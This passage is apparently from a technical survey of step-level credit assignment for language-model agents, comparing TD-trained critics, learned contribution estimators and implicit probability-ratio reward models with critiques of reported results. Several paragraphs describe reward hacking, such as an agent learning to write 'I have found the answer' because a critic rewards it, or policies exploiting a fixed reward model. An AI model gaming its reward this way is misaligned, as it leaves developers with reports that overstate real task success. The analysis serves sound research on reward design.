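When the environment's response is uncertain, this difference includes luck from the step before. In the film example, the first query had a 40 percent chance of finding the director's name, so its action value was 0.2. Finding the name raised the value of the situation to 0.5. If the second query was about as good as the agent's average query at that point, its action value was 0.5 and its advantage was zero. But the difference between the two action values is +0.3, so the second query gets credit for the first one's luck. This can happen even if the search engine always returns the same pages for the same query, because the contents of those pages can't be determined from the history.

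The progress term penalizes errors that would distort a comparison between neighboring steps, and it adds no information beyond the labels. If $e_t$ is the error $M_t - \hat Q_t$, the term equals $\beta(e_t-e_{t-1})^2$. It is zero if the model's scores are too high by 0.1 at every step, and large if they are too high at one step and too low at the next. When Xi and colleagues removed the term, performance fell with every method they used for choosing actions or attempts with the model.

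Their main experiments used the scores to guide an agent rather than to train one. In beam search, the agent keeps several partial attempts, samples several next actions for each, and continues from those with the highest scores. Beam search needs several copies of the environment, but training the scoring model does not. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B with eight partial attempts and eight sampled actions for each. WebShop is a simulated online shop, BabyAI is a grid world with text instructions, and TextCraft is a game of crafting items from ingredients.

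| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained agent, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a value-only model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with *AgentPRM* | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates, and the BabyAI figures are average rewards. Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so a success rate near 76 percent has a standard error of about four points. The lead on WebShop is much larger than this error, but the 0.7-point lead over the value-only model on BabyAI could easily be due to chance. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the lead over the value-only model on WebShop was smaller, at 62.5 to 57.5 percent.

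The value-only model learned from labels that copied a trajectory's outcome to each of its steps. It therefore differed from *AgentPRM* in its labels and in having no progress term, and the effects of these two differences cannot be separated from the results in the table.

Xi and colleagues also describe their method as more than eight times as compute-efficient as other reward models. This applies to choosing the best of several complete attempts at test time, where the agent needed about an eighth as many samples to reach the same performance when using their scores. It does not mean that producing TD labels takes an eighth as much compute as reruns.

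### TD labels compared with reruns

For the labeling comparison, Xi and colleagues took one trajectory per task and reran it 16 times after each step. The TD version used 16 complete attempts per task and no reruns. The rerun method generated 1.9 times as many tokens as the TD version on WebShop, 2.8 times as many on BabyAI and 1.5 times as many on the GSM8K math problems.

The TD-trained model also did better in every reported test. In the largest beam search, it scored 76.0 against 70.5 on WebShop, 89.8 against 88.3 on BabyAI, and 73.4 against 70.1 on math. When the models instead chose among 64 complete attempts, it led by 2.0 points on WebShop, 1.3 on BabyAI, and 9.7 on math.

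However, the rerun labels were hard, and with 16 reruns, hard labels give a 1 even to many positions that are unlikely to lead to success. Averaging the same 16 reruns would have kept much more information and required no extra compute. The TD model also learned from 16 different attempts per task, while the labeled steps in the rerun data all came from a single attempt per task. The experiment therefore shows that TD learning beat this particular use of reruns, but not how it would compare with averaged labels.

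The token savings were modest partly because the tasks were short. WebShop attempts ended after at most six turns. For a 20-step task, 16 complete attempts take 320 steps, about a tenth of the 3,360 needed for 16 reruns from every step, and the gap grows as tasks get longer.

Xi and colleagues also used the scoring models in reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft. The agent improved faster and more steadily with their model than with the other reward models. But they used only the model's score for the final step, as a single reward for the whole trajectory, so the experiment did not test whether separate rewards for each step help an agent learn. The paper presents the results only as curves, without final scores or a measure of variation between runs.

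### Contributions that add up to the outcome

A model can also learn to divide the outcome among the steps, which is called return decomposition. Zhang traces several recent methods for language models back to RUDDER, a 2019 method in which a sequence model predicts the outcome from each prefix. A step's contribution is the change in that prediction, so the contributions over a whole trajectory telescope, as changes in value do.

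Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a model to output the contributions directly. Their estimator is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a small network attached to its last hidden layer. It reads the task, the history and the current action, and outputs one number $\hat c_t$. Training minimizes

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat c_t - R\Big)^2$$

over ten attempts per task from an agent that has first learned from expert demonstrations. There are no step labels, and no prediction serves as the label for another.

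Contributions can add up to the correct outcome and still be individually wrong. For the successful film attempt, contributions of 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to the outcome of 1, but so do 0, 0, 0 and 1, which would leave the agent with the same delayed reward as before. Many different trajectories narrow the possibilities, since a useful action should appear more often in successful ones. But an estimator can still fit all of them by assigning the entire outcome to the last step, where it has access to the full history.

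Wang, Leong and colleagues motivate the method with a weakness of PPO. If all residuals before the end are close to zero, the advantage that GAE computes for step $t$ is roughly the final residual multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$, where $T$ is the last step. At $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is 36 percent 20 steps before the end and 8 percent 50 steps before it. The problem arises when the critic has not learned to distinguish good positions from bad ones. An accurate critic produces nonzero residuals throughout the trajectory, such as the +0.3 and +0.4 in the film example, which credit the useful steps directly.

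During PPO training, the reward for each step is

$$r_t = \hat c_t + 0.5\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the environment can execute the action and 0 otherwise. On unfamiliar games in ALFWorld, the household simulation, success rose from 73.9 percent with ordinary PPO to 79.1 percent. *ArCHer* reached 75.4 percent in the same comparison, and Choudhury's method reached 73.9.

PPO solved 99 of the 134 test games, and the full method solved 106. The agent solved 104 with either the check for executable actions or the learned contributions alone, so the simple check helped as much as the estimator. Wang, Leong and colleagues also tried replacing their step rewards with random numbers or an equal share of the outcome, and neither improved on ordinary PPO. This suggests that the estimator learned something about the steps, although the results of these comparisons appear only in a chart.

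The check can also change which behavior earns the most reward. Before discounting, an agent earns 10 points for 20 executable actions even if it fails the task, but only about 4 points in total for succeeding in six steps. Because the bonus is not potential-based shaping, the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The agents in these experiments still became more successful, but stronger optimization could favor long attempts that accomplish nothing.

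The benefit over PPO was largest in games that took 25 to 29 steps, where the number of completed tasks rose by 25 percent. In games of fewer than five steps, the method did worse than PPO. These groups are subsets of a small test, so the pattern is only suggestive. On the other two benchmarks, the method beat the next best method by little more than a percentage point, with success rates of 64.1 percent on WebShop and 53.4 percent in VirtualHome, another household simulation.

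*T2SPO* (2026) estimates progress with TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from examples in its input, so it does not need to train an estimator. The examples are past successful trajectories, and the system adds new successes as the agent improves. The method still needs some successful attempts to compare with. In tests on ALFWorld and WebShop, it had higher overall success than GRPO with models of two sizes.

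### Actions unlike the training data

Training pushes a policy toward responses that the critic scores highly. The critic will score some responses unlike any in its training data much too high, and the policy learns to produce them. TD learning can make this worse because it uses inflated predictions as labels for earlier steps. In the film example, a critic might give a high score to a confident answer given without searching, because it was never trained on such an answer.

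When the agent keeps interacting with the environment, it eventually tries such a response, and the critic can learn from the failure. The critic can't make this correction when the dataset is fixed. Zhou and colleagues showed the effect by training *ArCHer* on a fixed set of Twenty Questions games. With the usual policy update, the average score fell to −20, the worst possible result, compared with −16.8 for plain imitation of the same data.

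The critic in that run already used implicit Q-learning, which trains it to predict the better of the known outcomes without searching for the action with the highest score. Changing the policy update to advantage-weighted regression prevented the collapse. This update trains the policy only on responses in the data and weights each by $\exp(\beta A)$. Responses with a higher advantage count for more, but the update does not directly reward the policy for producing new responses that the critic overrates. With the same kind of critic, this update reached −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating only the best games. With a simpler critic, which learned the value of the policy that had produced the data, it still reached −14.5.

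For online training, they instead kept two estimates each of $Q$ and $V$ and used the lower of each pair to compute advantages. Two separately trained estimates are less likely to overrate the same response. But they learn from the same trajectories and share most of their network in *ArCHer*, so they can still make the same mistake, as Choudhury's separately trained PRMs did.

### Long histories and earlier mistakes

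Long trajectories give a critic a lot of text and very little feedback. Zhang cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. The critic must learn which of those tokens matter from a single pass or fail label at the end, and a wrong file name early on may matter more than thousands of tokens of program output. Kazemnejad and colleagues found PPO's critic unreliable even in mathematics, where the histories are much shorter.

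A critic may predict success accurately but still assign credit to the wrong steps. Zhang classifies critics as predictive proxies, whose scores do not measure what a step caused unless someone checks them against reruns or similar evidence. Suppose an agent usually writes "I have found the answer" before answering correctly. A critic can learn that this sentence predicts success and raise its score when the sentence appears. If that increase is used as a reward, the agent learns to write the sentence whether or not it has found the answer.

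Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, found a related problem in the internal activity of language models. They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal state whether its current step was correct, rather than a critic trained by TD learning. For training data, they took correct tool-use trajectories and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one earlier step to include a plausible error. They then compared how well the probes judged the same later step after a clean history and after a corrupted one.

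Probes that read the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, became much less accurate after an error. The hardest test mixed correct steps that contradicted an earlier mistake with wrong steps that fit the conversation. All three hidden-state probes ranked these steps no better than chance, and some tended to score the wrong steps higher. Using such scores as a reward would discourage the agent from correcting itself. A probe that read attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the text, did much better.

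The effect grew with distance. On ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use online services, the hidden-state probes were about 85 to 90 percent accurate when the error was in the previous step, but 60 to 68 percent accurate when it was seven or more steps back. A full critic may do better than these probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on clean histories. But critics built by attaching a small network to a language model's hidden states, as in *SPA-RL*, start from the same kind of information.

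*PAIR* combines the two signals. A first probe turns the hidden state $h$ into a score, and a second combines that score with attention statistics $a$:

$$s_1 = \sigma(w_1^\top h + b_1), \qquad s_2 = \sigma\big(w_2^\top [a; s_1] + b_2\big).$$

The second probe trains on both clean and corrupted histories, so it can learn when to override the first. Both probes stay fixed during reinforcement learning. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds because the policy has already computed the hidden states and attention patterns. The final score estimates whether a step is correct, not how much it changes the chance of success, so a correct but unnecessary search can score highly.

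Kim and colleagues then used the scores to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The success rate was 24.9 percent on GTA, a set of tool-use tasks, and 45.0 percent on ToolBench, compared with 18.5 and 38.8 percent with outcome rewards. Part of the improvement came from rewarding steps that scored above the average of earlier steps in the same attempt. Without that adjustment, the success rates were 23.0 and 41.5 percent. With rewards from GPT-4o-mini as a judge, they were 23.9 and 42.0 percent.

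The margin over the judge on GTA is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the test covered only 53 tasks. Kim and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints every 50 training steps and reported the best one, which tends to make results look better than choosing a checkpoint in advance.

Fixed probes also limit how far the policy can change. The policy's internal states shift as it learns, but the probes are still fitted to the old ones. Kim and colleagues used a very small learning rate so that the policy would not learn to raise its probe scores without getting better at the tasks within the 500 training steps. When the learning rate was about 17 times higher or more, the scores reached their limits within 100 steps, GRPO's advantages fell to nearly zero, and task success dropped sharply.

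## Implicit process reward models: reading step rewards from probability ratios

The critics and PRMs described so far output a number for each position or step. An implicit process reward model is instead an ordinary language model, and the reward for a step comes from comparing the probability it assigns to the agent's response with the probability a reference model assigns. Training requires only final outcomes, and scoring a finished trajectory takes one pass through each model, with no reruns. However, training constrains the total of the step rewards much more tightly than how that total is divided among the steps.

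### From a ratio to step rewards

Let $\pi_\phi$ be the reward model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, usually a fixed or earlier copy of the agent's own model. The reward for a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

$$r_\phi(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)},$$

where the positive constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The probability of a trajectory is a product with one factor for each response and one for each reply from the environment. The environment's factors are the same in both probabilities, so they cancel. The logarithm of a product is a sum, which leaves one term for each response:

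$$r_\phi(\tau) = \sum_t r_\phi(s_t,a_t), \qquad r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the first search by the agent in the film example has a log-probability of −12.0 under the reward model and −13.5 under the reference. The difference of 1.5 means that the response is about 4.5 times as likely under the reward model. With $\beta = 0.05$, the step's reward is 0.05 × 1.5 = +0.075. The other log-probabilities in this table are also invented:

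| Step | Reward model | Reference | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | −12.0 | −13.5 | +0.075 |
| Second search | −15.0 | −14.6 | −0.020 |
| Third search | −11.2 | −12.4 | +0.060 |
| Answer | −3.1 | −3.4 | +0.015 |
| Total | −41.3 | −43.9 | +0.130 |

The reward splits the same way across single tokens, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This also makes the reward sensitive to length. If the first search is 300 tokens long, an average difference of 0.005 per token is enough for the full +0.075. A long response can therefore get a high reward from many tiny differences in wording that are unrelated to the search itself.

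### Why a ratio can serve as a reward

The idea comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Suppose a policy has to earn a high reward $R$ while staying close to the reference, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. In a task without outside randomness, the best policy is

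$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cancels when two attempts are compared. This makes it possible to train the reward model on pairs, each with a better trajectory $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, by minimizing

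$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau^+) - r_\phi(\tau^-)\big).$$

Before training, the reward model usually equals the reference model, so all rewards are zero and the loss is 0.693. If the successful film attempt later has a total reward of +0.13 and a failed one has −0.05, the loss falls to 0.607.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Your Language Model Is Secretly a Q-Function*, connected the individual terms to action values. For the best policy under the penalty,

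$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which has the form of an advantage. The values $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include the future penalty for moving away from the reference as well as the outcome reward. They also describe the best policy, not the one that is currently collecting data.

In a simple special case, if training went perfectly, the reward model would behave exactly as the reference policy does in its successful attempts. By Bayes' rule, the probability ratio for a response would then be the chance of success after choosing it divided by the chance before. If the chances in the film example reflected only the agent's choices and not luck, the first step, which raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5, would receive a reward of 0.05 × log 2.5 = 0.046. The other three steps would receive 0, 0.029 and 0.005.

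These rewards rank the steps differently from the changes in value (+0.3, 0, +0.4 and +0.1) because they depend on the factor by which the chance of success grows, not on the percentage points it gains. A step that raises the chance from 1 to 2 percent gets the same reward as one that raises it from 40 to 80 percent. This favors early progress on hard tasks, where the changes are small and also hardest to measure.

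### Training on outcomes alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that the ratio also works without preference pairs. They trained a model on whether each math solution was correct and then read step rewards from it. The loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no prediction:

$$-\Big[R\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau)\big) + (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(\tau))\big)\Big].$$

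Here $\sigma(r_\phi(\tau))$ is the predicted probability that the solution is correct. A total reward of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a total of 2 gives 88 percent. On the MATH problems, this approach used less than 1/38 of the training data and outperformed a PRM trained on rerun labels in the style of *Math-Shepherd*.

Yuan and colleagues interpret the running total of the rewards up to a step as an action value. The running total satisfies

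$$\sum_{k \le t} r_\phi(s_k,a_k) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r_\phi(\tau)/\beta} \,\big|\, s_t, a_t\big],$$

where the average is over everything that could follow if the reference policy continued. The identity holds for any reward model, trained or not, because the model's probabilities for all possible continuations sum to 1. The running total is thus a kind of average of the reward model's *own* final scores, weighted toward the high ones. It tracks real prospects only if those final scores are accurate, including the scores for continuations that nobody has sampled.

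Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to reinforcement learning in PRIME (*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*). PRIME updates the reward model throughout training to keep the policy from exploiting a fixed model's mistakes, as happened in Choudhury's experiments. The updates use the outcomes of the policy's latest attempts, which the checker has already scored, so they need no extra labels. In the researchers' math and coding experiments, PRIME needed about 40 percent as many training steps to reach the same reward as training on outcomes alone.

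PRIME rewards each token separately and was built for tasks with a single response. In an agent's trajectory, the token rewards are spread over many responses, separated by text the agent didn't write.

### One reward per response: iStar

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents. Their method, iStar, repeats the following steps:

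1. The current policy attempts each task eight times.
2. A checker or a judge model scores the attempts, and the system forms pairs of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task.
3. The reward model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. The loss includes the agent's responses, with their reasoning, but no text from the environment.
4. Each response receives one reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ with $\beta = 0.05$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the attempts.
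5. The system normalizes the step rewards over all steps in the group, adds them to the usual group-relative advantage from the outcome, and updates the policy.

Standard DPO compares the model with a fixed copy from before training, while iStar uses the latest policy as the reference. The reward therefore measures how much more likely a response is under the reward model than under the current policy. As the policy becomes more likely to produce that response, the ratio moves back toward 1 and the reward shrinks toward zero.

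An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows that when the policy still equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, maximizing the step rewards moves the policy in the direction that most quickly reduces its KL divergence from the reward model. The reward model is a language model trained with DPO on the agent's own attempts, so iStar in effect combines ordinary training on outcomes with imitation of a second agent that learned from comparisons.

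The earlier version also claims that the step rewards are potential-based shaping and so leave the best policy unchanged. According to the proof, an unwanted term disappears when $\pi_{\text{old}}$ equals the policy in training, but it disappears only if $\pi_{\text{old}}$ equals the separate, fixed reference model used in the proof. The rewards can be written as changes in a running total, but that total must be zero at the end of a trajectory to guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and it is not. The conference version drops the theorem and claims only that the loss amounts to learning step rewards whose sum predicts which trajectory is better.

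### Results with iStar

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make irreversible mistakes. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The GiGPO method compares actions taken from the same recurring state.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
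|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The 9.1-point improvement over plain RLOO on WebShop is much larger than the variation between runs. The 2.4-point lead over GiGPO is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.8 points if the ± figures are standard deviations. Liu and colleagues also selected each method's best validation score, which tends to favor methods whose results fluctuate during training.

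iStar reached plain RLOO's final WebShop score in 105 training steps, about twice as fast. The reward model adds some computation to each step, but running the agent takes most of the time, and agents trained with iStar finished in fewer turns. Its main cost is memory for a second model, which the researchers suggest merging with the policy in future work.

In VisualSokoban, the agent received the board as an image, but the reward model was a text-only version of Qwen2.5. It probably had to judge moves from the agent's written reasoning, without access to the board. This makes it less likely that the gain came from the reward model recognizing good and bad pushes, though the rewards may have encouraged a more useful style of reasoning.

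To compare step and token rewards, the researchers ran each version of iStar once. WebShop success was 76.6 percent with plain RLOO, 82.0 with token rewards and 89.1 with step rewards, which assign one reward per response. On VisualSokoban, token rewards reached 89.1 percent and step rewards 93.0. One explanation is that the reward model may favor or disfavor individual words for reasons unrelated to the task, and this noise partly cancels when added up over a response.

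The size of this difference is uncertain. The 89.1 percent came from a better-than-average run, and the method's three-run average was 86.5 percent. The method is also sensitive to its settings. WebShop success ranged from 78.1 to 89.1 percent across seven combinations of $\beta$ and the weight on the step rewards, and the main experiments used the best combination. Doubling the step-reward weight from that combination left iStar only 1.5 points ahead of plain RLOO. Adding the common penalty for moving away from the original model lowered success to 82.8 percent.

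In the third benchmark, SOTOPIA, agents pursue private goals in conversations such as price negotiations, and GPT-4o rates how well they achieve them from 0 to 10. In hard scenarios, the score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2 and 7 percent, but the paper reports them as "14%" and "48%", even in its final conference version.

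On the same benchmark, a policy trained directly with DPO on fresh preference pairs scored 6.68 in hard scenarios when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 7.92 for GRPO. Learning from comparisons alone was much less effective than training on outcome scores, but adding it to outcome-score training improved results slightly.

### A critic with access to the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model information that the agent does not have. In its tasks, an agent works with a simulated person on a program or a web page and has to find out what the person wants. During training, the system already has a reference solution $c$, and it includes this solution in the critic's input. The score for a response of $L$ tokens is

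$$A_\phi(s_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{<l}, c)},$$

where $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th token. The division by $L$ keeps long responses from earning more just because they have more tokens.

Suppose the person wants a function that ignores empty entries but has not said so. Judged from the conversation alone, a question about empty entries may seem to waste a turn, but a critic that also sees the reference solution can learn that such questions tend to lead to correct programs. Only the critic uses the solution, so the agent doesn't need it after training.

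The critic learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories through a DPO-style loss that sums each trajectory's turn scores. The system then samples several responses at each turn, ranks them with the critic, and trains the policy to prefer the higher-ranked ones. On the researchers' collaboration benchmark, this raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. The reference solution makes turns easier to judge, but the loss still depends only on each trajectory's total score.

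### Dividing up a conversation's outcome

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies implicit rewards to conversations with a simulated user. Its method, ITPO, trains the reward model as PRIME does, then adds up the token rewards within each turn. ITPO uses PRIME's loss with scores anywhere between 0 and 1, so the loss is less restricted than Liu and colleagues suggest when they describe it as applicable only to outcomes of 0 or 1.

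A variant called Norm-ITPO uses the turn rewards only to decide each turn's share of the actual outcome:

$$\tilde r_k = R \cdot \frac{\exp(r_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\eta)},$$

where $r_k$ is the implicit reward for turn $k$ and $\eta$ sets how unequal the shares can be. For example, implicit rewards of 0.3, 0 and 0.1 with $\eta = 0.1$ give shares of 84, 4 and 11 percent. The shares always add up to the outcome, even when the scale of the implicit rewards drifts during training, as Wang, Chen and colleagues observed. But if the outcome is zero, every turn gets zero, so the method cannot distinguish good turns from bad ones in a failed conversation.

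The experiments covered document writing, medical consultations, and math tutoring in which the student reveals the problem bit by bit. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with several algorithms. The table shows task scores with RLOO, before any length penalty. In the random split, each turn receives a random share of the outcome.

| Reward | Math tutoring | Document writing | Medical consultation |
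|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| PRIME | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The random split is a useful comparison because it gives each turn its own reward without any information about which turns mattered. ITPO clearly beat it in writing and medicine, so the learned division probably contained some of that information in those tasks. In math tutoring, the random split did slightly better than ITPO, and Norm-ITPO beat the random split by only 2.5 points. The table doesn't show the variation between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

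Wang, Chen and colleagues report that Norm-ITPO improved on ordinary RLOO by 34.4 percent in math tutoring, measured by a combined score that subtracts a penalty for long outputs. Accuracy rose from 29.1 to 32.5 percent, while the average output shrank from 1,440 to 620 tokens. Much of the improvement therefore came from shorter outputs.

They also compared the turn rewards with human judgment. Three experts agreed on the best and worst turns in each of 32 conversations, for a total of 64 choices. ITPO's highest and lowest rewards matched 47 of these choices, and Norm-ITPO's matched 48. Random guessing would match about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro, asked to make the same choices, matched 58. This is good evidence that training on outcomes alone can produce sensible turn rewards. However, the experts judged the quality of each response, not how much it changed the outcome, and identifying the best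 and worst turns is easier than ranking the ones in between.

### When the environment is random

The derivation of DPO assumed that the agent's choices alone determine a trajectory. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, worked out what changes when search results or a user's replies are partly random. For the best policy under the penalty, the reward at a step becomes

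$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

Without randomness, the value terms cancel between neighboring steps and leave only the starting value, which is the same for every attempt at the task. With randomness, adding up the steps gives

$$R = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

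The last sum measures luck. In the version of the film example where the first query finds the director's name 40 percent of the time, the value afterward is 0.5 if it finds the name and 0 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.2. If we ignore the penalty, the luck term is +0.3 in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

The log-ratio for the query is the same in both cases because it depends only on the query and the history before it. This is an advantage over rewarding changes in value, which credits the agent for a lucky search result. But a method that learns from trajectory pairs, such as iStar, treats the total of the log-ratios as if it fully explained the outcome. When the difference in outcome was due to luck, the loss still raises the probability of the successful attempt's responses and lowers the probability of the failed attempt's. This effect averages out over many pairs, but it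 adds noise in the tasks where outcomes are least predictable.

Oh and colleagues therefore use the log-ratio to estimate the advantage, for which the formula of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues still holds when the environment is random. They compute the log-ratio between a published model already trained with reinforcement learning and its base version, so they don't need to train a reward model. They call this log-ratio the progress advantage.

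This relies on the strong assumptions that the published model is the best possible policy for its training objective and that the reference is the model its training started from. Developers rarely publish that intermediate model, so the ratio between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, for example, also reflects everything the model learned from imitating examples, such as how to format a conversation. Oh and colleagues extend the argument to algorithms that use clipping instead of a KL penalty. But clipping only limits how far each update moves the model from the previous policy, so many updates can still take it far from where it began.

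The progress advantage also differs from an ordinary advantage in that its average is positive. The average log-ratio over the trained model's own responses equals the model's KL divergence from the reference, and KL divergence is never negative. Simply summing the scores therefore tends to favor longer attempts. Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores into step scores and step scores into a trajectory score, including averages, minimums and maximums.

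They used the scores to choose among finished attempts, not to train an agent. With eight attempts per task on four agent benchmarks, choosing by progress advantage instead of at random raised average success from 33.1 to 38.8 percent with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7 to 62.1 percent with Qwen3.5-9B. Always choosing the best attempt would have reached 45.4 and 67.5 percent, respectively. The gains were largest on WebShop and on airline customer service. On AgentDojo, a collection of office and travel tasks, the chosen attempts did worse than a single attempt in which the model always picked its most likely next token.

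These results use the best of the 25 combinations for each benchmark and model, selected on the same tasks. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and also tested one fixed combination for all settings. With the fixed combination, the method's average rank for choosing among attempts worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, which was still the best of the eight methods. Its average rank for predicting whether an attempt had succeeded worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge.

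In a separate test on WebShop, the progress advantage chose a successful attempt for 35 of 100 tasks, and the *AgentPRM* of Xi and colleagues, a reward model trained specifically on WebShop, did so for 33. That difference is too small to show which is better, but the progress advantage did about as well using only two existing models.

Oh and colleagues tested how much the reference and the randomness of the environment matter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two small games, so they knew the exact starting model. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, they sampled 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles and used the progress advantage to pick one. With the true reference, the chosen attempt succeeded every time. With the base model as the reference instead, the success rate was only 4.1 points higher than with a random choice. In FrozenLake, where moves go in the intended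 direction only 80 percent of the time, all three references they tried helped by similar amounts, but the choices remained far from perfect. This fits the theory, because the log-ratio measures the quality of the decisions and leaves out the random slips that often decided the result.

### What the total leaves open

The DPO loss and the loss of Yuan and colleagues both depend only on each trajectory's total reward. In the table for the film agent, the step rewards add up to +0.130. As with the contributions in *SPA-RL*, if the answer received all of this reward and the searches received none, either loss would be the same on this trajectory.

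The reward model's probabilities must also sum to 1 in every situation, so the model cannot raise the implicit reward of every possible response at once. Whether this constraint determines how the total reward is divided among steps depends on how many different attempts the training data contains.

Suppose an agent makes only two choices. It searches for either the film's title or its lead actor, and then opens either an encyclopedia page or a fan site. The reference gives each option a probability of 0.5. In one attempt, the agent searches for the title, opens the encyclopedia page and succeeds. In another, it searches for the actor, opens the fan site and fails. Here are two reward models that fit this pair equally well:

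| Response | Reference | Model that credits the search | Model that credits the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the title | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Encyclopedia page after title search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Search for the actor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fan site after actor search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both models give the successful attempt a total of $\beta \log 1.4$ and the failed one $\beta \log 0.6$, so the two models have identical losses. A third attempt would help distinguish them. If the agent searched for the title, opened the fan site and failed, the model that credits only the search would give this failure the same total as the success.

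If the totals for all four possible attempts were accurate, there would be only one way to divide each total among its steps, because the identity for the running total averages the final scores over every possible continuation. But a language-model agent can write an enormous number of responses at each step, and iStar samples eight attempts per task. For most steps, the share of the total therefore depends on how the reward model generalizes from other tasks and other wording.

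That generalization can go wrong in ways that don't show in the total. Like a critic, the reward model can learn to reward a sentence just because it is common in successful attempts. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which log-ratio rewards relied heavily on superficial features of the text and generalized to new kinds of text less well than did reward models with a separate numerical output.

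Gao and colleagues measured the consequences on math problems. They trained reward models based on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and tested them on ProcessBench. The task there is to find the mistake in a written solution, and the score is F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes. They also used the models to choose the best of several complete solutions. The last row shows their own method, which trains the same kind of ratio differently.

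| Reward model | Finding mistakes (F1) | Choosing a solution (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio trained with DPO | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Ratio trained on outcomes | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Ratio trained at every prefix | 39.1 | 28.1 |

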